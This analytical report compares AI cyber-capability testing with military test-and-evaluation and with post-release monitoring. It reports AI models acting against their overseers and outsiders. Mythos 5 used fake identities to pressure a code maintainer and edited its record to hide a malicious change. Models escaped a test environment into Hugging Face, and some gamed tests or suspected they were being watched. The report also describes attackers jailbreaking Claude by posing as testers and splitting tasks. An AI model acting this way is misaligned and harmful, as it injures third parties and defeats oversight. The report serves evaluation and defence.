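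OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors may also ask to speak to other employees, but a worried engineer is less likely to speak frankly if the employer has to know about the conversation first.

Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will also receive the unredacted report. This is a little like the Pentagon Director's right to bypass acquisition officials. But the Director's reports on major weapons go to Congress, a separate branch of government, while the committee is part of the foundation's own board.

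*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) is harsher, and argues that METR is neither independent nor well enough staffed, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. METR's disagreement over the threshold is evidence that those ties have not silenced it. The disagreement does not answer the criticism about authority, which seems to me the stronger one, because Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

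Testing by a contractor raises a different problem. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Accenture also helps businesses and governments use AI, so it brings knowledge of how organisations use it in practice. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. An investment that large gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic content. Anthropic itself says there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

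### Placing the tests on the grid

All these testers belong in the lower row of the grid of independence and realism, though some barely qualify. Their column depends on the purpose of each test.

| Arrangement | Independence | Realism | Closest defence counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | Government tester | A whole attack, but on a simulated network without defenders | Government developmental test |
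| AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Two government testers; the public could already use the model | The same simulated network | Government developmental test of a nearly finished product |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Nonprofit, but OpenAI approved the text | Final checkpoint on set software tasks | Third-party developmental test |
| METR at Anthropic | Nonprofit inside the company | Records of real work by staff and models | Integrated testing |
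| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Outside team, with limits on interviews | Partly real, since it covers internal use as well as tests | Integrated testing |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Outside team that OpenAI approves | Mostly a review of OpenAI's own tests | Early operational assessment from other people's data |
| METR at OpenAI | Sets its own priorities within an agreed training run | Records from actual training | Developmental test during construction |
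| Goodfire at OpenAI | Outside specialists who mainly serve OpenAI's researchers | Model internals during training | Contractor's developmental test |

METR's evaluation only loosely matches integrated testing. METR used Anthropic's data and reached its own judgement, which is the central idea of integrated testing, but military testers would also have planned the data collection together. The table omits Accenture because Accenture and Anthropic are still working out how its evaluation will operate.

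Goodfire's role is the most clearly developmental, because it helps find and fix faults: OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve the models. Embedding evaluators earlier in training is a form of shifting left, which makes outside testing more developmental, no matter how independent the evaluators are.

### Whether an outside attack test is operational

Suppose Pentagon testers copied the enemy's network, deliberately built in a route to the server, and ran the depot agent against the undefended copy. They would learn a lot about the agent, but an operational test agency would still want to know whether it worked against defenders who could notice it and disconnect the server.

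AISI's range tests have the same gap. CAISI lists, among the differences between The Last Ones and a real network, that the range has a deliberate attack path. The model tested can also differ from the product, as the first Mythos Preview checkpoint did and as any model does when testers switch off its safeguards. The developer gets the results while it can still change the safeguards. Testing of this kind resembles an adversarial developmental test on a closed range, with engineers waiting for the findings.

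A government institute with no model to sell can do most of the job of operational testing, even without typical users or safeguards. It can independently measure a whole mission, from the first look around the network to complete control. Typical users matter less when an agent works alone, because there are no tired operators who might forget a procedure or share a password. Testing without safeguards is also right for some real threats, such as a thief who has copied the model's weights.

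Testing without defenders would mislead a commander, but it can help a risk evaluator who wants an upper bound on a model's capability. A model that cannot take over an undefended network will hardly do better against a defended one with the same tools and computing budget. While models kept failing, evaluators could therefore use AISI's ranges to answer much of the operational question without adding defenders.

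That advantage disappears once a model succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve tests, but this doesn't show whether it would defeat a competent security team nearly always or hardly ever. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI wrote that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the most capable models, and it began work on ranges with active monitoring and incident response.

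The reply also works better for some models than for others. With a closed model, most attackers have to get past filters and account checks, so a test with these turned off answers only part of the question about release. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can modify it and run it without the developer's account checks. The conditions in the institutes' test of Kimi K3 were therefore quite close to those an attacker would soon have, except that the test had no defenders and did not include any extra training or computing the attacker could afford.

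## What makes an AI cyber test realistic

A cyber test can be realistic in one respect and artificial in another. For example, AISI's range The Last Ones requires a whole attack, but nobody defends the network. Differences between a laboratory and real use can also raise or lower results, so the table covers each main part of a test separately.

| Part of the test | What a laboratory usually supplies | What real use supplies | Likely effect on measured success |
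|---|---|---|---|
| Test article | One model version with its safeguards off, a plain harness and a limited number of tokens | A filtered product for most people; an unfiltered model for a thief or a user of open weights; better tools and more tokens for a determined attacker | Weak tools and low budgets depress it; removing safeguards raises it above what most users could achieve |
| Target network | A few machines with a deliberate route to the goal | Hundreds or thousands of machines, some patched and some forgotten, with no guaranteed route | The deliberate route inflates it; a lack of forgotten machines can depress it |
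| Defenders | None, or alarms that nobody answers | Staff and software that can notice an intruder and cut the connection | Inflates it |
| User | A short prompt, then no further help | Anyone from a beginner to a team of specialists who steer the model and check its work | Depresses it compared with expert use |
| Attack goal | A flag, a crash or control of one machine | Money, stolen data or disruption, from any victim the attacker likes | A simple goal inflates it; a fixed target depresses it |

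Errors in opposite directions might cancel out, but a tester could not tell from the score whether they had. If an agent with too few tokens takes over an undefended network in three of ten runs, its success rate with enough tokens against a defended network could be higher or lower.

### Computing budgets

Most evaluations stop a model after a fixed number of tokens, so a model that was close to finishing gets the same score as one that would never have succeeded. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, shows how much the limit can change the results of cyber tests.

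*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. The models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and five also attempted The Last Ones with up to 100 million. Each model had five attempts at each task and was told whether it had succeeded, but it received no hints about partial progress.

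Success rose steadily with the token budget. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget reached 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks, even by the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

The budget also greatly affects estimates of a model's time horizon. AISI estimated 80% horizons for its capture-the-flag tasks at two budgets.

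| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The current frontier, in mid-2026 | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

The fitted trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the larger computing budget. AISI used the smaller budget for its earlier estimate that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, so that estimate partly reflected how much computing AISI had allowed.

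Token limits affect long tasks most. AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it, across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks. Token use rose roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long would need about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person an hour needs millions of tokens, and one that takes a week needs billions. By that estimate, even the 100 million token limit on The Last Ones is too low to show whether a model could carry out an intrusion that would take a person a week.

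This relationship is approximate because individual tasks vary widely around the trend, and later models may need fewer tokens for the same work. Extra computing also does not help with every kind of task. On a health benchmark in the same study, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Cyber tasks probably benefit because an agent can run its exploit, see that it has failed and try again.

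No single budget is realistic. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report success over a range of budgets, since the high end shows what a well-funded attacker could achieve and the low end shows what almost anyone could. The high end is not very expensive. At Mythos 5.2's list price, 100 million tokens cost between $800 and $4,000, depending on the mix of input and output.

### A real network and better tools

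*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared how well ten security professionals and several AI agents found vulnerabilities in a large research university's real computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. Every participant received an account with a student's permissions. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work, and the researchers counted only the first ten hours of the longest agent runs. They scored each finding for technical difficulty and severity.

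The researchers also built a harness called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents and a separate module checks their findings. Its better set-up, which used several models, submitted 11 findings, nine of them valid. It scored 95.2 points and came second, behind a professional who scored 111.4.

The results for one model, GPT-5, in different harnesses are more useful for designing tests.

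| Harness running GPT-5 | Score on the university network | Tasks solved on Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 53.2 | 48.6% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 38.6 | Not reported |
| CyAgent, a simpler research harness | 19.4 | 45.9% |

On Cybench, a collection of short exercises, ARTEMIS did only slightly better than CyAgent, and Lin and colleagues attributed the difference to chance. On the real network, ARTEMIS scored almost three times as high as CyAgent. Each network score comes from a single run, so the exact ratio means little. Still, a laboratory that had compared the two harnesses only on short exercises would have had no reason to choose ARTEMIS, and with CyAgent it would have underestimated GPT-5 on a large network.

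The real network also contained oddities that a range designer might not have thought to include. Eight of the ten professionals took over a Windows machine through a graphical remote-control page. ARTEMIS handled graphical pages badly, reported some minor faults in that one and moved on. But it broke into an old server that none of the professionals could break into. Their modern browsers would not load the server's login page, and ARTEMIS did not need a browser.

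ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than the professionals. In one case it reported a successful login when the server had redirected it back to the login page.

The researchers contrast $18 an hour for an agent with $60 for a professional, but the $18 set-up, which used GPT-5, came seventh. The set-up that came second cost $59 an hour.

This test was more realistic than a range, but it lacked normal defences. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked, which made success easier for both people and agents. The time limit made success harder, since most professional tests last one or two weeks. The sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests. The models are far behind today's, so the ranking is weak evidence of how current agents compare with professionals.

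### Adding defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports tests of AI attackers with and without AI defenders. The ranges included commercial training networks, eight scenarios with 2 to 30 machines, and two military-grade ranges with about 15 and 20 machines. The attackers' success ranged from 41% to 100% without defenders and from 0% to 55% with them.

These results support the expectation that undefended ranges inflate success. However, the effect varied so much between scenarios that evaluators cannot use it to adjust the results of other tests.

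The defence depended heavily on the monitoring equipment, since a defender cannot respond to an intrusion that no sensor records. Anyone who describes a range as having active defenders should therefore also specify what those defenders can see. The choice of defending model mattered less than one might expect. In two of the settings, a smaller model that an organisation could run on its own computers did as well as a frontier model.

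AI defenders watch a network without the interruptions that a company's security staff face, but they may lack the staff's knowledge of what is normal on that network. The attackers in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* may therefore have faced a harder or an easier opponent than they would in a real company.

Evaluators could learn something about detection even without active defenders. They could install the alarms an ordinary company uses, leave them unanswered and record how far the agent gets before setting off a serious one. An agent that took over a network in 32 steps but set off a serious alarm at step 3 would be much less worrying than one that completed the same attack and reached step 30 unnoticed. A range that counts only completed attacks would give both the same score.

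### Users and goals

In a laboratory, the user often just gives the model a prompt and lets it run. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a case study by the UK's science department (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes frontier models used by people who knew the systems and cared about the results.

Staff from nine government organisations met weekly and used the models to look for vulnerabilities in the government's public code. The teams built their own tools. One team passed each finding through six AI stages, each challenging the one before, and a person then checked every line. Another ran ordinary scanners and had the models combine the results into possible attack routes.

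The teams made 407 findings, including critical weaknesses that could have let outsiders bypass a login, obtain data or run their own code. The organisations fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding.

That cost is low, but it excludes staff time. A finding was also not necessarily a new or usable way into a system, and some of the weaknesses were already known and contained by other protections. DSIT and NCSC do not separate the new findings from the known ones or estimate what the same people would have found without AI. The case study is therefore good evidence that skilled users can get useful work from these models, but not of how much the models added.

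It also suggests why a test without a user can underestimate a model. A specialist can discard false alarms and direct the model to the promising leads. Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities that professionals had found and it had missed. With hints, it found each one in at least one trial, so its main difficulty seems to have been noticing the weakness, and an expert user could have helped with that. A beginner could help less and might believe the false alarms.

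Laboratory goals are also simpler than real ones. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) object in *From Controlled to the Wild* that existing tests score hacking agents on predefined goals, such as capturing a flag or reproducing an exploit, in simplified or narrow settings. A criminal who has gained control of a server still has to find something worth stealing, get it out and turn it into money. A test that ends when the agent captures the flag leaves out these steps, so its results overstate the chance that an attack would make money.

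A fixed target has the opposite effect, because a laboratory agent has to keep attacking the network it is given, while a criminal can give up on a difficult company and try another.

Agents may also reach a goal in ways the test designer did not intend. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. If a shortcut exists only because of how the test is built, the score overstates the model's skill against a real network.

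### Accrediting a range

Before an operational test agency relies on results from an artificial network, someone with the necessary expertise and authority has to accredit the network as realistic enough. They normally base this decision on verification, which checks whether the network works as its designers intended, and validation, which checks how closely it resembles the real environment in the respects that matter to the test.

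Suppose testers build a copy of the enemy fuel depot's network to test the Pentagon's attack agent. To verify the copy, they check that the machines are connected as planned and that the scheduling server stops when somebody shuts it down. To validate it, they compare its software versions, settings and normal traffic with intelligence about the real depot. They then list the remaining differences and judge whether any could change the test result.

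Accreditation covers only the stated use. If the copy has the depot's servers but not its alarms, an agency could reasonably accredit it for measuring whether the agent can stop the fuel schedule, but not for measuring how soon the defenders would notice. Accreditation is also only as reliable as the information it is based on, so it would mean little if nobody knew how the enemy had configured its network.

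AI ranges seem to have no formal equivalent, although evaluators do some of the same work. CAISI has listed ways The Last Ones differs from a real network, which is part of validation. AISI limited its conclusion about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended networks, much as an accreditor limits the approved use of a range. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI is also adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and that an agent can solve them by the intended route, which is verification. But the institute that builds a range also decides what its results mean, and nobody else has to certify that the range is good enough to inform a decision about release.

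Validating an AI range is harder in one way than validating the copy of the depot, which has to match only one site. A model could attack millions of companies, and no range can faithfully copy them all. To judge which companies a range resembles, an accreditor would need data on how a sample of real companies arrange, patch and monitor their networks. Evaluators would then at least have to specify what kind of company network they mean, such as a dentist's office or a bank.

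### Testing with safeguards off and on

A test with safeguards off measures what the model can do, while a test with safeguards on measures what a user can get the product to do. The Pentagon makes a similar distinction when its red teams attack a unit both as outsiders and as insiders. The insider attack shows how much damage is possible once the outer protection has failed, even if most attackers would never get past that protection.

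The results with safeguards off apply to people who steal the model, users of open-weight models, and trusted customers whose filters the developer has relaxed. They also show the developer what would happen if somebody found a complete way around the filters. The results with safeguards on apply to an ordinary account and show how much the safeguards reduce the danger.

If a developer tested a model only with safeguards on, a low score could mean either that the model is incapable or that it is highly capable but held back by a filter that someone will later defeat. Testing only with safeguards off would not show whether the public can reach the capability measured.

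The same model can also refuse in one harness and cooperate in another. In the university test, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code refused the task, as did a research harness running GPT-5, but Lin and colleagues saw no refusals with ARTEMIS, which used the same underlying models. A developer that tested refusals only in its own coding agent would have greatly overestimated the protection. Tests with safeguards on therefore need to include third-party tools wherever the developer allows customers to use them.

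Anthropic had to combine both kinds of evidence after its models broke into real systems during tests with safeguards off, because the incidents alone could not show which protections would have worked. It examined three of the four incidents in depth and checked which protections would have stopped them. The cyber classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that supervise Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning would have led the monitor to classify the target as simulated.

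Testers need to run whole attacks against the protected product, with an attacker who can adapt and try again. They cannot simply multiply the success rate by the share of harmful requests that get past a filter. If a filter catches each step of an attack only 10% of the time, and the steps are independent, a 32-step attack has about a 3% chance of getting through. A filter that looks weak on single prompts could therefore be quite strong against a long attack. But an attacker could also split the work into harmless-looking pieces, or find one trick that gets every step through.

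### The July 2026 incident

AISI had usually given models internet access in its cyber tests, because real attackers have it and agents needed it to download tools. In July 2026 this access led to attacks on people who had nothing to do with the test.

AISI ran seven models on a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the two ranges. It did 122 runs in total, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert.

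| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged the change in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

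AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from their test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this incident from Anthropic's own, in which a configuration error had caused the earlier break-ins. Both AISI and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) point out that the test conditions also differed from ordinary use, because the safeguards that ship with general-release models such as Fable 5 were off.

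Several faults in the test made the behaviour more likely. The task was hard, and in some runs an error in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended scope. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought the instruction necessary for models with alignment training. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. But these faults do not fully explain the behaviour, since some agents acted the same way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

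Access to the open internet also made the test's results less reliable. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. AISI could not restore GitHub between runs, as testers can with a closed range, so the 43 runs of Mythos 5 were not independent. The share of runs that went wrong, nine out of 43 (about 21%), is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance that a fresh run would go wrong.

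In a hazard assessment like the Pentagon's, evaluators would have considered before the first run whom the agents could reach. AISI had accepted the risk for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved. It now requires evaluators to justify internet access for each test, and is building finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test. Such controls might let an agent download the tools it needs while preventing it from opening an account or writing to a stranger. That would keep most of the realism AISI wanted.

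### Replaying the incident

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the attack for AISI without internet access. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of an agent's work with a summary. They took such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the responses.

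With about four of the 16 pieces of evidence added, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16. Adding a section that told it not to attack as well reduced this to three of 25 samples, which is a much larger effect than the evidence had but not enough to replace a closed network.

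In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cyber challenges and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
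| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The two zeros probably have different causes. When Opus 5.5 did not go through with an attack, its reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have attacked more often if the simulation had made attacking easier.

If a model suspects it is being tested, the results are weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use, because it may act differently when it thinks the situation is real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to suspect an alignment test.

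The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. Anthropic built a simulation, inspired by its earlier incidents, in which the only solution to the task lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so in about 30%. Mythos 5 did worst in both studies, so that finding looks fairly solid. But the rate for Mythos 5.1 was 0.3% in one study and about 30% in the other, and neither figure can be used to estimate how often it would attack outsiders in real use.

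## Monitoring after release as continued operational evaluation

Some faults appear only after a system is in use, so the Pentagon keeps testing weapons and software already in service. AI developers monitor how people use their released models for a similar reason. Monitoring can show how real attackers use a model against real victims, which no test range can reproduce, but this use isn't planned as a test and the developer sees only part of it.

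### Testing a system in service

Follow-on operational testing begins after the decision on full-rate production. AcqNotes' *Follow-on Operational Test and Evaluation* describes it as similar in realism to the initial operational test, though it may use fewer test items, normally taken from systems already in the field.

The Department of Defense lists several reasons that can prompt a follow-on test: a need to check earlier repairs, a modification, a drop in performance, a new environment or mission, or a new threat or target. It wants more dynamic follow-on testing for systems that change quickly, including those with AI, and wherever adversaries change their methods quickly. Tests of how well a system survives an attack also continue throughout sustainment, when the services operate and maintain it.

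After a system is released, data from its use helps testers decide what to examine. For the Pentagon's offensive cyber tools, this includes data from real operations. Under DoD's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024), operators monitor the system's performance. Testers use help-desk reports and "escaped defects" (faults that earlier tests missed) to improve tests of the next version. Developers run regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. Operational testers also check that a rollback, or return to an earlier version, works under realistic conditions.

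Suppose the Army starts to mount its new handheld radio in armoured vehicles, and the help desk receives 30 complaints about lost connections. The complaints are a reason to test the radio in vehicles, but the Army cannot calculate a failure rate from them, because the help desk does not know how many calls the crews made or how many crews had the problem and never complained. A test team puts ten radios in vehicles, makes 500 calls and records 60 failures, a rate of 12%. The manufacturer then fits a better antenna, and the team makes another 500 calls to see whether the rate has fallen.

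### How a developer monitors a released model

Monitoring starts with automated filters, and *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses them. On its most capable models, filters block individual requests for prohibited work, such as developing ransomware. Other requests could come from either an attacker or a defender, so Anthropic routes the riskier ones through a programme that verifies defenders.

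Investigators then look at the whole account, because an attack can consist of requests that each look harmless. Guru and colleagues summarised what each of 832 banned accounts had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. They added these three parts together. Multiplying them would have given a score of zero to a user who had built working malware but had no known victim.

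Anthropic bans the accounts, notifies victims where appropriate, and shares technical clues with authorities and other companies. It publishes selected cases in threat reports.

Anthropic also used the findings to expand its filters to cover techniques like lateral movement, which means going from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, but it was the strongest marker of a high-risk user. A filter that recognises it would therefore catch few accounts, but those accounts would tend to be dangerous.

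A developer can also turn a case into a new test. It could reconstruct the attack in a closed environment and replay it as a regression test against every later version of the filters. It could also give new models the same tools and task to see how much further they get. Developers have published less about this step than about the others.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company considers the group Chinese and state-sponsored. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

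Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pattern and volume of requests, which peaked at several per second. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as starting an intrusion, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. The estimate measures labour, so it does not show how well Claude would have done without that human judgement.

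Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

To get past Claude's safety training, the operators posed as security company employees who were testing defences. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. By then some of the intrusions had succeeded.

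Anthropic did not name the version of Claude involved, so outsiders cannot compare the campaign with that model's system card. Tests of a later model still give some idea of its ability. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed AISI's range The Last Ones. Judging by such results, the 2025 model may well have been unable to take over even a small, undefended network by itself. The spies did not need it to work by itself, because people could correct its mistakes and only a few of the 30 targets had to be weak enough.

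### Intrusions in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the table, "Claude" means models from the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families.

| Operators | Scale | Claude's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations targeted; hundreds of gigabytes stolen | Ran much of the phishing, carried out parts of the intrusions and rebuilt malware that security products had detected | Chose each target and refined the automated workflows |
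| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion collective | In one supply-chain theft, data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company | Did nearly all the work in that theft | Set general goals and demanded payment |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | About 50 organisations targeted; data or access from at least three | Searched for unknown vulnerabilities and scouted targets around the clock | Built the system and took part in intrusions |
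| Russian-speaking extortion operation | About 30 AI companies attacked in roughly four days | Scouted and attacked in parallel | Set the scope for each target |
| One French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations targeted; access to at least 14 | Helped develop an exploit and other tools, managed other agents and reviewed code | Chose political targets and published stolen data |

The Russian-speaking extortion operation tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and none of them worked.

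The share of an attack that the model carries out is a poor measure of the damage the attack does. According to Anthropic, people directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions. Automation mainly made attacks cheaper and faster. In one case, an attacker went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

These accounts come from the company whose product the attackers used, but some parts have outside support. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own report on how the Russian group reached hotel guests through compromised Wi-Fi.

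An exact comparison with earlier tests is again impossible because Anthropic identifies the models only by family, but the cases clearly differ from those tests in some ways. The attackers mostly relied on stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched systems. Developers' exploit-writing tests provide little evidence of how well a model can run a phishing operation, as one did for the Russian group. The extortionists linked to ShinyHunters usually started with stolen credentials, whereas a model in The Last Ones starts without any, which makes the range harder at the start. The activist and the attackers of AI companies could also spread their efforts over dozens of targets.

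The Chinese-speaking group's work was closer to what developers test. In one month, its agents produced more than a dozen possible vulnerabilities in network equipment that were previously unknown. Opus 4.6 had looked weak at a related task, writing exploits for known Firefox flaws. The two results are compatible, because network equipment may be easier to attack than a browser and a possible vulnerability is not yet a working exploit. The group may also have used a later Opus model, and its agents had specialised tools, a growing knowledge base and far more time than a normal test allows.

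Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which had scored highest in its tests before release, and it credits their safeguards. That explanation is plausible, but Fable's filters send many cyber requests to an older Opus model, so some attacks that began on Fable may have continued on Opus.

OpenAI has reported an intrusion that involved no user. In July 2026, its models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face while trying to solve a cybersecurity evaluation. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model and some to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents had used a shared software store to communicate with one another in May and had compromised it in early July, causing an outage. METR did not design its June test of Sol to show whether a group of agents would attack its way out of a test environment.

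OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the intrusion as unsafe. Monitoring after release could not have helped, because the model mainly responsible had no users outside the company.

### Why monitoring is not a test

Testers fix the model version, the target, the number of attempts and the definition of success, whereas in monitoring users decide most of these things and the developer has to reconstruct them afterwards. The activist gained access to at least 14 of 42 organisations, but this does not mean that Claude has a 33% success rate, because nobody knows how many attempts the activist made on each organisation or how well protected each one was.

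Published cases are not a representative sample. Anthropic chose its 2026 cases because they were notable or new. Guru and colleagues studied only banned accounts that they could describe in enough detail. Of those accounts, 69% used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, and 6.5% used it for lateral movement. Someone who read only the dramatic cases would get a misleading idea of what most detected attackers do.

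A developer also sees only the activity on its own service. The activist's agents compared findings from different AI models, so Anthropic probably couldn't see part of that operation. Misuse can be hard to detect even on the developer's own service if attackers use stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid account, because the requests then seem to come from a legitimate customer. The activist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, and an attacker linked to ShinyHunters used one for about three weeks.

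The estimated number of intrusions depends heavily on the detection rate. Suppose a developer finds 12 AI-assisted intrusions on its service in a year. If it detects a share *d* of all intrusions, the true number is about 12/*d*. The last column of the table covers a year in which the developer finds none. It gives the largest number of intrusions that would have at least a 5% chance of all going unnoticed, assuming that the developer detects each one independently.

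| Detection rate | Estimated true cases if the developer finds 12 | Possible true cases if it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 | 1 |
| 40% | 30 | 5 |
| 10% | 120 | 28 |
| 2% | 600 | 148 |

The same 12 cases could therefore mean a small problem or a very large one. Trends are just as hard to interpret. If the developer finds 24 intrusions the next year, but better filters have raised its detection rate from 10% to 40%, the estimated true number has fallen from 120 to 60.

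This problem affects one of the main findings of Guru and colleagues. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from about 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second, and they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. In principle, it could explain the whole increase. For example, suppose each half has 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk accounts. If the developer detects 40% of the low-risk accounts in both halves, but 20% and then 50% of the higher-risk ones, it finds 400 low-risk accounts each time, and 200 and then 500 higher-risk ones. The higher-risk share of detected accounts rises from 33% to 56%, although the attackers have not changed.

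Guru and colleagues also saw users shift from building malware towards tasks inside networks they had already entered. This makes it more likely that a real change occurred, but the evidence came from the same detection system.

A developer could estimate its detection rate by staging attacks. Testers would open ordinary accounts and use them to attack a closed range without warning the monitoring team. If the team found 15 of 20 staged attacks, the observed rate would be 75%, with a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 54%. These estimates would apply only to real attackers who behaved like the testers, and a careful spy might be much harder to find. The exercise would still be an operational test of the monitoring system, because the testers would have set the conditions and counted the attempts.

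If the detection rate is unknown, monitoring gives only a lower bound on misuse. One confirmed intrusion can disprove the claim that a model is no help to attackers, but finding none does little to support it. A company choosing safeguards needs an upper bound, so it cannot rely on monitoring alone.

### Limited release to vetted users

Low-rate initial production gives the Pentagon real units to test before it commits to full production. The nearest equivalent in AI is release to a limited group of vetted users, as with Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected partners under the name Project Glasswing. According to Guru and colleagues, the company wanted to study the model's offensive capability and design safeguards before a wider release.

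Limited release can supply some of the data missing from ordinary monitoring. The developer knows who its customers are, so it can ask them to record what they do, and it could make reporting a condition of access. A bank that used the model to attack its own systems could report how many attempts it made, which defences were active, how far the model got and how often a specialist had to help. The developer would also learn what experts can achieve with their own tools and computing budgets, and how often its filters block legitimate work.

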